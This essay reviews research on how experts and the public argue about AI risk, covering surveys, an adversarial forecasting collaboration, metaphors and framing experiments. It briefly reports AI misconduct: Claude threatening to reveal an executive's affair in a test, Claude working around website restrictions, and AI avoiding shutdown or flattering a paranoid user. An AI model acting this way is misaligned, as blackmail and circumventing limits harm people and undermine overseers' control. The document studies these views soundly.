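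Causal premises are still the largest single source of conflict here, at 42.3%. Researchers could test two of the speakers' predictions. Five speakers expected people to substitute AI for human partners, and four worried that companies would exploit users' attachment to manipulate them.

The evidence that companionship differs from other topics is weaker than the raw shares suggest. Guests use more evaluative premises on this topic, so these premises would be at the root of 25.7% of conflicts by chance alone, close to the observed 29.6%. The 255 conflicting pairs in this comparison also come from only 34 optimistic and 25 pessimistic conclusions, each of which appears in many pairs. When Truong and colleagues treat the conclusions, rather than the pairs, as independent observations, the 95% confidence interval for the evaluative excess is −8.8 to +17.2 percentage points. The definitional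 excess isn't statistically significant either. The study supports the claim that values come up more often in this debate, but not that they cause more conflict than their frequency would predict.

### Can the models be trusted?

Two independent reviewers checked 200 extracted chains. Neither found invented content, and 196 of the chains raised no reservations from either reviewer. This is good evidence that the models' extractions are faithful to what guests say.

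It is weaker evidence about what the guests left unsaid. A reviewer can confirm that an unstated premise would complete the argument, but not that the speaker believes it. The person with the useless phone assistant might be assuming that failing technologies stay harmless, or that their phone is about as good as AI gets, which is a factual claim and much easier to correct. Either premise would complete the argument, so the model has to choose one. It would also assign a premise to a speaker who hadn't thought the matter through.

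Agreement among the models doesn't rule out this problem. All three were probably trained on many of the same arguments about AI, so they may supply the same familiar premise even when the speaker had something else in mind.

The reviewers' check also covered only the extraction of chains. For the later comparison of chains, the study reports how often the models agreed with one another. All three agreed on whether a pair conflicts in 86% of cases on existential risk, 76% on employment and 73% on relationships. The two models that worked separately traced a conflict to exactly the same place only 55% to 60% of the time. Truong and colleagues also cite earlier research, by two of them and another colleague, in which language models diagnosed conflicts nearly as well as people but attributed too many of them to causal beliefs. The same bias could explain part of the study's finding that causal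 premises are among the main sources of conflict in all three debates.

### A survey of AI experts

Researchers can ask people about their premises directly instead of guessing them. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. Those who thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Field calls this set of beliefs the "controllable tool" view and contrasts it with the "uncontrollable agent" view that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

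LeCun and Yampolskiy would fit the two descriptions well. But correlated answers don't show that experts divide into two camps, because the same pattern would appear if they were spread along a single scale, with most near the middle. Many experts gave mixed answers. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both.

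Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. It is also unclear which causes which, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

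Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts, including a news article that didn't mention existential risk, and their views barely changed. This suggests that unfamiliarity with the arguments isn't the main obstacle, but it is weak evidence. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, and they read for only a few minutes. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and those interested in safety may have been more willing to reply.

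### Eight weeks of argument

Spending much more time on the disagreement had little more effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptical of existential risk from AI, including nine superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The other eleven were experts concerned about the risk, recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

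The median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The median concerned participant put it at 25% at the start and 20% at the end. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. This fits the podcast study, in which most of the conflict over existential risk came from forecasts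 and causal claims.

The forecasters also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

Smaller disagreements over several premises can produce a gap this wide. Suppose the case for catastrophe has seven steps, each depending on the ones before. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance arrives at about 21% (0.8⁷), while someone who gives each step 38% arrives at about 0.1%. Those totals are close to the two groups' final forecasts, but no single step explains the gap. A method that looks for contradictory premises would have trouble detecting this, because it captures what people assert better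 than how confident they are.

The groups also differed in how much they trusted arguments with many steps. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting. The concerned participants gave them more weight, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

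People are stubborn in debates on other subjects too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in similar projects reported a change in beliefs, while 24% reported none and about 41% gave a more complicated answer. Among the AI forecasters, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about the risk. Even people who spend weeks on the arguments seem to rely partly on the views of people they trust.

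## Reasons people give in their own words

Unlike many podcast guests and expert forecasters, most people have not spent years thinking about AI. To learn how they reason, researchers usually ask an open question and sort the replies into themes, which they call coding. The replies depend a good deal on the question. People who have just read a sentence about extinction tend to compare AI with other threats, while people who are asked only a general question about their fears tend to mention jobs, misuse and false information.

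### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* records how Americans explained their doubts in 2023. The statement, published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier survey by the same research organisation, 59% of respondents agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The researchers then showed it to 1,101 new respondents from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to explain their answers briefly. They coded the replies of the 342 who disagreed.

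| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | Heuristic it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Contrast: is AI as bad as nuclear war? |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Ease of imagining: can I picture it happening? |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Extrapolation from the present: what can AI do today? |
| People will keep control of AI | 8.8% | Familiar category: is it a machine that people program? |
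| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | Overall feeling: do I like AI? |
| AI isn't capable of harm | 5.0% | Human likeness: does it think and feel as people do? |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | Association: where have I heard this before? |

A reply could contain several reasons. The smaller shares come from few people, about 30 for control and 10 for science fiction. Rethink Priorities coded the reasons but didn't test for heuristics, so the heuristics in the table are guesses.

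Some of these guesses are safer than others. One respondent felt that "we're not close to this" because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take dictation. That is almost the same as the invented remark about the phone that can't set a timer. Another respondent recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". This respondent seems to be using a different rule of thumb, that a warning can be ignored if it hasn't come true for decades.

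Many of those who said "not yet" treated that as a sufficient reason for their conclusion. Rethink Priorities points out that the conclusion needs further premises, such as that AI won't become dangerous soon and that people could respond in time if it did. The coders counted only what people wrote, whereas the podcast study used language models to fill in unstated premises, so it makes little sense to compare the two sets of figures.

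People often based their reasons about control on what a computer is. "It will only do as programed," one respondent wrote, and another couldn't see why someone wouldn't just shut the computer off. Fewer people counted on regulation. Those who thought AI incapable of harm often said that it has no emotions or consciousness, which suggests that they pictured a dangerous AI as one with human motives. Two people doubted that AI could do much without a body.

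The respondents who mentioned benefits gave more varied reasons. Some expected AI to do more good than harm, some wanted rules for it but not strict ones, and one disliked "the fearful/pessimistic approach". That last reply could reflect a general liking for AI.

The most common reason, that other problems matter more, was partly a response to the statement's wording. The statement names pandemics and nuclear war, and many replies compared AI with them ("It's not nuclear war bad"). Some people probably read "alongside" as a claim that the three dangers are equally serious, and rejected that claim without thinking AI harmless. But respondents also often raised climate change, which the statement doesn't mention, so the wording can't explain all of these replies. Younger respondents gave this reason more often than older ones (43.3% against 27.8%), perhaps because of climate change. That analysis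 was exploratory, and confirming the difference would require a larger sample.

Rethink Priorities also warns that the replies could be rationalisations. A person might dismiss the statement because it sounds hysterical, and then write that climate change is more urgent. Others might have several reasons, and would still disagree if someone refuted the one they wrote down. So the shares show which justifications came to mind in 2023, but are much weaker evidence about which counterarguments would have worked.

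People can also reject the statement without thinking AI is harmless. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), only 6% of adults rated AI's risks for society as low or very low, too few for Pew to analyse their reasons.

### What people fear when nobody mentions extinction

In the same Pew survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025, 57% rated the risks of AI as high or very high. Pew asked this group for their main reason in their own words. The most common reason, given by 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think critically. Another 18% worried about the accuracy of information, 17% about people's ability to control AI, and 11% about crime and other misuse. According to New Space Economy's account of the survey, 9% cited job loss.

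*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) asked 330 Americans to write down what they feared and hoped for from AI. The sample resembled the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. Participants mentioned lost jobs 144 times, more than twice as often as irresponsible use (66), misinformation (55) or AI becoming uncontrollable (49). Another 19 mentions were about AI gaining consciousness. Some of the fears about work were specific. One participant pointed out that a company doesn't have to give AI health insurance or time off.

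People who answer aloud have similar worries. The polling firm Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults between 23 March and 3 April 2026 for *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). It first asked them only how they felt about AI. The largest group, 33%, were concerned but had mixed feelings. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job loss, and the loss of truth through misinformation and deepfakes. A few respondents said that even the people building AI don't seem to be in control of it.

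Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes by far the largest collection of answers, from 80,508 interviews in December 2025 with users of the company's chatbot, Claude, in 159 countries. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, and Claude also coded them. The most common concern was that AI is unreliable (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%), the loss of human autonomy (21.9%) and the decline of people's own thinking (16.3%). Existential risk came last of the 13 main themes, at 6.7%. More people (11.7%) complained that AI is too restricted, a concern that people who don't use AI would be unlikely to have.

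The 6.7% figure is a poor estimate of how many people in general worry about existential risk. The interviewees had found Claude useful enough to keep using it, and they chose to be interviewed by it. The interview also asked about their hopes before asking whether AI could develop in ways that go against their vision or values. Someone who has just described wanting AI to handle the paperwork will naturally think of AI getting the paperwork wrong. Some people may have softened their criticism because they were talking to the company's own product, although many complained about its mistakes.

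The three studies that published shares or counts give very different impressions of how job loss compares with loss of control.

| Study | Who answered | What they were explaining | Job loss | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreira and colleagues | 330 US adults | Their fears | 144 mentions (44 per 100 people) | 49 mentions (15 per 100 people) |
| Anthropic | 80,508 Claude users | How AI could go against their vision or values | 22.3% | 6.7% |
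| Pew Research Center | US adults who rate AI's risks as high | The main reason for that rating | 9% | 17% |

People mention jobs about three times as often as control in the fears study and among Claude users, but in Pew's survey they mention control almost twice as often as jobs. This is probably partly because Pew asked for the main reason, and about risks to society, while participants in the fears study could list any worry, including about their own job. Someone who worries mostly about misinformation but also about work would count towards job loss in the fears study, but probably not in Pew's.

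The researchers also defined their themes differently. Pew's example of a worry about control comes from a man who expects society to be too slow to regulate AI. Anthropic might have put his answer under "governance" (14.7%) or under "autonomy and agency" (21.9%), which includes AI making decisions without oversight. Its existential risk theme (6.7%) is narrower, covering topics such as superintelligence, extinction and AI that nobody can control. If Anthropic had counted worries about autonomy as worries about control, the same responses would have given a figure of at least 21.9% instead of 6.7%.

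### The same people, different questions

When studies get different answers, the cause could be the questions they asked, the people who answered, or both. The effect of the questions is easier to see when the same people answer more than one.

In a second task, Moreira and colleagues asked their 330 participants to imagine looking back from ten years in the future and choose what they wished "we" had spent money on. Each participant saw ten pairs of items from a list of 40, which the researchers had compiled from *Time* magazine's interviews with 100 influential people in AI. Avoiding AI that operates without human oversight came third, and "Prevent AI from destroying humanity" came sixth. None of the top ten items was about losing work, although the same participants had mentioned lost jobs three times as often as uncontrollable AI.

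The change of question may be only part of the explanation. Between the two tasks, participants had to read the fears and hopes of at least five of the influential people, which could have made them think of new dangers. They may also doubt that spending money would save jobs. Still, the paper's headline finding that the public fears AI getting out of control fits the ranking much better than it fits what people wrote before they saw the list.

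Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) shows a similar gap. In that survey, 51% of adults were extremely or very concerned that AI will make people worse at doing things on their own, but only about 15% of all adults gave the erosion of abilities and connections as their main reason for rating AI's risks as high (27% of the 57% who rated them that way). Ready-made items, such as the 20 possible harms listed in Anthropic's Public Record survey, show which worries people recognise as their own, while open questions show which ones they think of first.

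Answers can depend heavily on a question's wording, even when the question is open. Slingshot Strategies told respondents about an AI executive's forecast that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, then asked how this made them feel about AI. Fear of job replacement, or firm opposition to it, came up in 48% of the answers. Because respondents were reacting to an alarming forecast, this figure doesn't show how many would have raised the subject themselves. The answers are more useful as examples of reasoning. A 79-year-old woman doubted "that robots buy consumer goods" and concluded that mass unemployment would bring down the whole economy.

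The firm's questions about war are harder to interpret. Respondents leaned against the use of AI in war in general, but a plurality supported the US military's use of it to find targets in Iran. Slingshot Strategies attributes the difference to one question being abstract and the other specific. But the questions also opened with different information, which alone could have changed the answers. The general question began with the news that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The question about Iran began with the military's own account of how quickly AI had helped it identify over 2,000 targets.

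The spoken answers also show that people can use the same comparison to support opposite views. In 2023, a few people told Rethink Priorities that fear of AI comes from watching too many films. In the spoken poll, a 62-year-old woman cited Hollywood films as a reason to oppose AI in war, because "it never ends well". A researcher who counted mentions of science fiction would group these people together despite their disagreement.

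The wording of the question also affects how many people appear to have no worries. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) asked people to describe their concerns about AI with social skills or to write that they had none, and 36.5% expressed no concern. Moreira and colleagues required at least 70 characters for each written answer, so even participants without fears had to write something. Claude users faced no minimum length, and 11% expressed no concern, ranging from 8% in North America to 18% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Those without concerns tended to compare AI with electricity or the internet, or to trust that people would adapt. The subjects of these studies also differ, but explicit permission to have no worries probably accounts for some of the gap.

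### Failures that people have seen for themselves

Many of the reasons people give come from their own use of AI. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 Americans, most of them in August 2025, about AI that generates text and images. Each participant read one of 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Some read only about an ordinary use, such as asking for a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy, and had to describe something that could go wrong. Others also read what went wrong, such as the recipe containing nuts.

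Participants who had to think of a failure themselves mostly described poor output (27.8%) or hallucination, where the chatbot makes things up (26.7%). They rarely mentioned malicious use, or developers who collect and use data improperly, though the researchers had written scenarios with both in mind. Li and colleagues conclude that people are alert to failures in a chatbot's answers but often unaware of failures that begin in its design and release.

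The evidence that people are unaware of dangers is weaker than the evidence about which ones they notice. The question asked for "something" that could go wrong, so participants who knew of several dangers could name just one. Most of the scenarios also put the participant in the role of the user, and as Li and colleagues acknowledge, few people will imagine themselves misusing the system. Participants readily believed in a misuse when the researchers described it. Everyone who read about high school students getting Waso to write their essays thought something similar was very likely to happen.

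The situation in the scenario also affected which harms people thought of. When they explained their general opinion of AI's impact, the harms they mentioned most were job losses (12.8%), environmental damage (11.6%) and the loss of creativity or critical thinking (10.4%). The scenarios prompted a much wider range. People thought of physical injury when the scenario involved a nut allergy, and of people learning false facts when it involved a quiz night, although the chatbot's failure in both cases was a lapse of common sense. They named much the same harms whether or not they had read about the failure. Someone who doesn't mention physical injury in a general survey may simply not be thinking of a situation where AI could cause it.

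Nearly all of these participants (93%) used generative AI, and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey that Li and colleagues cite. The few non-users were more likely to mention data collection. One objected that the technology "is built on the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism", which sounds like a reason to avoid it altogether. A study of users will tend to miss people who avoid AI for that reason.

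In Anthropic's interviews, Claude users were much more likely to have experienced some of the problems they discussed than others. About 37% discussed unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and 79% of those had run into it themselves. The 37% is higher than the 26.7% who named unreliability as a concern because it counts remarks made anywhere in the interview. About 18% of users discussed economic displacement, but only 4% had experienced or witnessed it, while the other 14% expected it.

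What people expect from AI can be based partly on their own work. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) compared users' worries about their own jobs with their exposure, meaning how much of the work in their occupation people already give to Claude. Users in the most exposed quarter mentioned a threat to their job three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. Software engineers, for instance, worried more than elementary school teachers. Among people whose work AI had sped up, those with the largest gains in speed were the most worried. People whom AI had slowed down were also worried, including artists and writers who found it no help in their own work but feared it would take their market.

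This suggests that at least some people are reasoning from what they see AI do at work rather than just repeating headlines. But the interviewer didn't ask everyone about their job or whether it was at risk. Claude inferred both from what people happened to mention, and a programmer who uses Claude for work is more likely to bring up work than a teacher who uses it to plan holidays.

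## Metaphors and humanlike descriptions of AI

People who struggle to explain what they think of AI can often say what it reminds them of, and the comparison may reveal an attitude they wouldn't otherwise put into words. Such descriptions may also shape attitudes, for example if reading that AI "thinks" makes it seem more dangerous. A survey can show whether people who call AI a thief also distrust it, but testing whether that description makes other people distrust it requires an experiment.

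### Metaphors from 12,000 Americans

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,000 Americans on Prolific each month from May 2023 to August 2024, with some gaps. They asked for "the best metaphor for how AI works", and participants completed the sentence "AI is like … because …". The researchers had 11,790 metaphors after removing answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's.

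A language model gave each metaphor a vector that reflected its meaning. An algorithm then sorted similar vectors into 50 groups, which the researchers merged by hand into 20. About one metaphor in ten fitted none of them.

The most common comparisons were with a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). Smaller groups compared AI to a child (4%), a teacher (3%), a friend (2%) or a god (1%). Only 57 people (0.5%) called it a thief, and none of the 20 groups was about weapons. Many of these people may still have been worried about AI, because the question was about how it works. Someone who compares AI to a calculator, for example, may still expect to lose their job to it.

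The researchers also scored every metaphor for how humanlike it makes AI sound. A language model estimated which pronoun would best replace "AI" in the sentence:

humanlike score = log [P("he" or "she") ÷ P("it")]

A metaphor counts as humanlike if its score is above zero. "AI is a teacher" counts because "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher". But any comparison with a human job may count, even if the person only meant that AI does the same tasks.

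To score warmth, the researchers averaged the vectors of words associated with warmth and subtracted the average for words associated with coldness. Each metaphor scores between −1 and 1, depending on how closely its vector points in the resulting direction. They scored competence the same way. On average, metaphors in all 20 groups scored as competent, and those in every group but "thief" scored as warm. But these scores can miss a warning. One participant compared AI to a dog that can be "gentle and loving" but might suddenly bite, and this metaphor was scored as warm.

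Over the study period, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and comparisons with computers and search engines became less common. Changes in the sample may explain some of these shifts. White participants made up 74% of the sample in May 2023 but 63% in August 2024, and participants of colour tended to give warmer and more humanlike metaphors.

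### Who describes AI as humanlike, and who trusts it

Women, older people and people of colour were more likely to describe AI as humanlike. (The researchers grouped non-binary people with women.) Older participants and participants of colour also trusted AI more, but women trusted it less than men did. Cheng and colleagues worry that people who see AI as humanlike are more likely to rely on it too much. This concern applies less to women, who were also less willing to use AI.

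"Older" here means over about 37. Cheng and colleagues describe their sample as nationally representative, but about two-thirds of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and people aged 65 or over made up at most 2.7% of any month's sample. The study therefore provides very little evidence about how retired people see AI.

The metaphors people use for AI are related to how much they trust it and how willing they are to adopt it. The researchers measured trust by asking whether AI would be accurate, safe and good for most people. Demographics, the date and how much people used AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors raised this to about 15%, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and human likeness raised it to 21%. The same additions raised the figure for willingness to adopt AI, which included sharing one's feelings with it, from 10%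 to 18%. People tended to trust AI less if they called it a thief and more if they called it a brain or a god.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't show what causes what. Someone may choose "thief" because they already distrust AI. Participants also gave their metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so writing "thief" could have lowered the trust they then reported.

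### How an analogy carries an inference

In *Analogical Reasoning*, Gentner and Smith (2012) call the familiar side of an analogy the "base" and the side being explained the "target". A person matches relationships in the base with those in the target, then uses something they know about the base to fill a gap in the target. The result is a "candidate inference".

In Yann LeCun's comparison of AI with jet engines, jet engines are the base and AI is the target. Engineers correspond to AI developers, and engine failures to AI failures. Decades of small improvements made jet engines safe, so the candidate inference is that similar improvements will make AI safe too. People carry over only some of what they know about jet engines, such as how they became safe but not what fuel they burn. The inference is only as strong as the similarity between what made jet engines safe and what would make AI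 safe, and Roman Yampolskiy's warning about irreversible failures is a reason to doubt that similarity.

The first comparison people think of may not be the most informative. Earlier research described in *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) found that people tend to remember cases that look similar on the surface more than cases that share a deeper structure, although other researchers later disputed this. If the finding holds for AI, a chatbot will remind people of a person because it talks, even if it works more like something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes using an analogy to suggest an idea from using it to justify a conclusion, which usually requires a much closer match.

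LawAI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies for AI and the policy concerns each one emphasizes. The table below compares three common analogies, drawing partly on that list.

| AI as… | Control | Motive | Regulation | Where the analogy breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | The user decides what it does | None of its own | Product safety rules and liability | An AI agent can take steps that its user neither requested nor foresaw |
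| A new species | Difficult, and perhaps impossible if it outcompetes humans | Survival and reproduction | Containment, or perhaps rights for AI | Companies build, copy and modify AI systems, which did not evolve by natural selection |
| A nuclear weapon | Whoever holds it decides whether to use it | None of its own, so the danger comes from states and terrorists | Treaties, inspections and limits on who may build it | People use AI for ordinary purposes, can copy software far more easily than a warhead, and may not have to "launch" an AI system for it to act |

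The nuclear comparison makes AI sound much more dangerous than the tool comparison does, but both suggest that a human decides what happens. Someone who accepts either may find it hard to imagine AI escaping human control. The species comparison makes that easy to imagine, but it does so by suggesting that AI has an animal's drive to survive, which is questionable.

Showing that an analogy fails doesn't show that its conclusion is false. For example, an AI system with no survival instinct might still resist being shut down because it can't finish its task once it is off. Whether an analogy fails also depends on which similarities it is meant to show. The 2023 extinction statement compared AI with nuclear war only in how urgent the dangers are.

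Some researchers try to revise the tool analogy instead of replacing it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines an "agentic tool" as a system that pursues the goals people give it and acts with some independence, without humanlike intentions or moral responsibility. This definition fixes the most obvious problem with comparing an AI agent to a hammer. But it leaves open how reliably the system will keep to the goals it is given, which is a large part of the disagreement about control.

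### Does humanlike wording change people's views?

Research on other subjects suggests that a metaphor can change opinions to a limited extent. LawAI cites a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order policies, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on policies resembling public health measures. Most of the "virus" group still favoured law and order.

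In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested humanlike descriptions of AI on Americans without a background in computer science. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading three articles. The researchers kept the responses of 815 people who passed a reading test.

Four of the five packets were neutral explainers about large language models, which power chatbots, or recommendation systems, which suggest things like films and products. Each subject had a humanlike version and a plainer one. To make the text less humanlike, the researchers replaced verbs that suggest a mind, or rewrote sentences to describe people using the AI instead of the AI acting by itself. For example, the humanlike version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer one referred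 to "the mechanisms behind them".

Hou and colleagues compared the versions with a Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = P(results if wording matters) ÷ P(results if it doesn't)

They treat values above 3 as moderate evidence of an effect, values below one-third as moderate evidence against one, and values in between as inconclusive. When they combined the two subjects, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes, including loss of control, responsibility for harm and AI's overall impact on society. The results for these 12 were roughly four to nine times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

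This is better evidence against large effects than against small ones. When the researchers analysed the two subjects separately and assumed that any real effect would be half as big, most comparisons became inconclusive. Hou and colleagues also point out that a single reading session can't show what years of humanlike descriptions might do.

### What the severe-risk articles changed

The fifth packet tested whether people's views could change at all in one session. Its 97 readers saw excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Anthropic's account of an artificial test in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

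Readers' average rating of AI's impact on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, where higher scores are more positive. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, which is overwhelming evidence of a change. Confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85, with a Bayes factor of about 37. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after, which could have distorted this result. But readers of the four neutral packets answered the same questions and their confidence rose slightly, so the change in questions probably doesn't explain the fall.

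The result on loss of control was inconclusive, and the change in questions matters more here. Before reading, participants rated fairly mild statements, such as that people may rely too much on AI. Afterwards, they rated stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Average agreement fell in all five groups, probably because the later statements were harder to accept.

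The severe-risk articles may, however, have made people more worried about losing control than a neutral explainer would have. All five groups began with nearly the same average agreement, between 3.17 and 3.23. Afterwards, readers of the severe-risk articles averaged 3.07, compared with 2.81 to 2.88 for the two packets on language models and 2.44 to 2.49 for the two on recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues don't report a test comparing the severe-risk group with the others.

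There was moderate evidence that the articles did not change views on replacing human workers or on how responsible users and developers are for harm. The paper also reports "strong evidence" that readers described a chatbot in more humanlike terms afterwards, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, which is inconclusive by the paper's own standard.

The severe-risk packet combined examples, expert warnings, alarming language and a comparison of AI's power to that of nuclear weapons, so the experiment can't show which of these changed people's minds. It also didn't test whether people's views change when a writer calls AI a weapon instead of a tool. The neutral packets varied verbs and grammar, which is a much subtler change.

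### Blame for a particular harm

Humanlike wording may have more effect on how people judge a specific event. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), Petersen and Almor gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", whose dangerous health advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a cure. In the other, a company had designed Dr. A.I. to give advice, and the cure was something it generated.

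Students with little experience of AI held it more responsible when the story presented it as acting by itself. In the statistical model, this version also reduced the blame on the company. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the AI's average responsibility rating was almost identical in both versions (49.9 and 49.1 out of 100), and the company's was slightly higher when the story presented the AI as acting by itself.

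In an experiment reported in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, participants read about an AI system described either as a tool that a human artist used or as an artist itself. Those who read the second description attributed more responsibility for the art to the AI.

These results are compatible with those of Hou and colleagues, who asked about responsibility in scenarios unrelated to the articles participants had just read. A story's wording could influence whom readers blame for its events without changing their general views of AI.

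## Whether the common arguments hold up

Most everyday arguments about AI risk leave a premise unstated. The fair way to test one is to supply the most modest premise that would make the conclusion follow, then ask whether that premise is true. As with analogies, an argument that fails this test can still have a true conclusion.

| Argument | What must also be true | What the dispute is mostly about |
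|---|---|---|
| AI can't do this yet, so it can wait | Danger is far off, or people will get enough warning to prepare | Forecasts |
| It does only what it is programmed to do | It does only what its developers intend | Facts |
| It has no feelings, so it has no motive | Only something with feelings or drives would act against people | Facts, and what counts as a motive |
| Other threats are more urgent | Attention to AI comes at their expense | Forecasts and values |
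| It is science fiction | Ideas that appear in fiction don't come true | Forecasts, once people stop arguing about the label |
| A more intelligent species dominates a weaker one | Intelligence explains human dominance, and AI would be like a rival species | Facts and forecasts |
| Experts are worried | They are experts on this question, and others don't contradict them | Facts about the experts |
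| Technology always escapes control | The pattern has no exceptions, and AI will follow it | Historical facts and forecasts |

### "AI can't do this yet, so it can wait"

If danger is thirty years away and safeguards take ten years to build, people can safely wait twenty years before starting. They can't safely wait for a warning that will come only three years before the danger. The argument for waiting therefore holds only if people have a confident forecast or a warning that comes early enough, and today's failures don't give them either.

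El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes a scholarly version of the argument. In 1965, I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to improve its own design could set off an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi argues that sixty years without one should make people more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near future.

How much more sceptical depends on how surprising those sixty years would be if the danger were real:

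new odds = old odds × P(no explosion so far, if the danger is real) ÷ P(no explosion so far, if it isn't)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and a 90% chance that we would have seen no intelligence explosion by now even if it were. The lack of an explosion so far should lower their estimate only to about 18%. Good's idea was about machines that surpass their designers, so decades without such machines are weak evidence against it.

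El Louadi also points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as models approached the top. El Louadi's description of progress up to 2025 as smooth is better supported, though a smooth rise can still cross a dangerous level. Any argument based on what nobody has observed also needs regular updating, and El Louadi's evidence ends in November 2025, before the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026.

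### Programming, motives and science fiction

"It does only what it is programmed to do" is true in the sense that computers execute their code. But the argument depends on the stronger claim that AI does only what its developers intend. Developers of modern AI write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers in response to feedback, and nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions on real websites. The impact was minimal, but this is enough to refute the stronger claim. A defender could reply that developers will correct such behaviour when they see it, but that is a prediction, and it is more plausible for minor failures than for one that leaves nobody alive to correct it.

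The claim that AI has no motive to harm people is harder to refute. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues for it from biology. Living things die unless they maintain themselves, so natural selection gave them drives to survive, compete and dominate. A chatbot does nothing to maintain itself and stops if the power fails. Users and developers select AI for usefulness, which Heylighen thinks makes it submissive. On this view, a more realistic danger is a chatbot that worsens a user's paranoia by agreeing with it.

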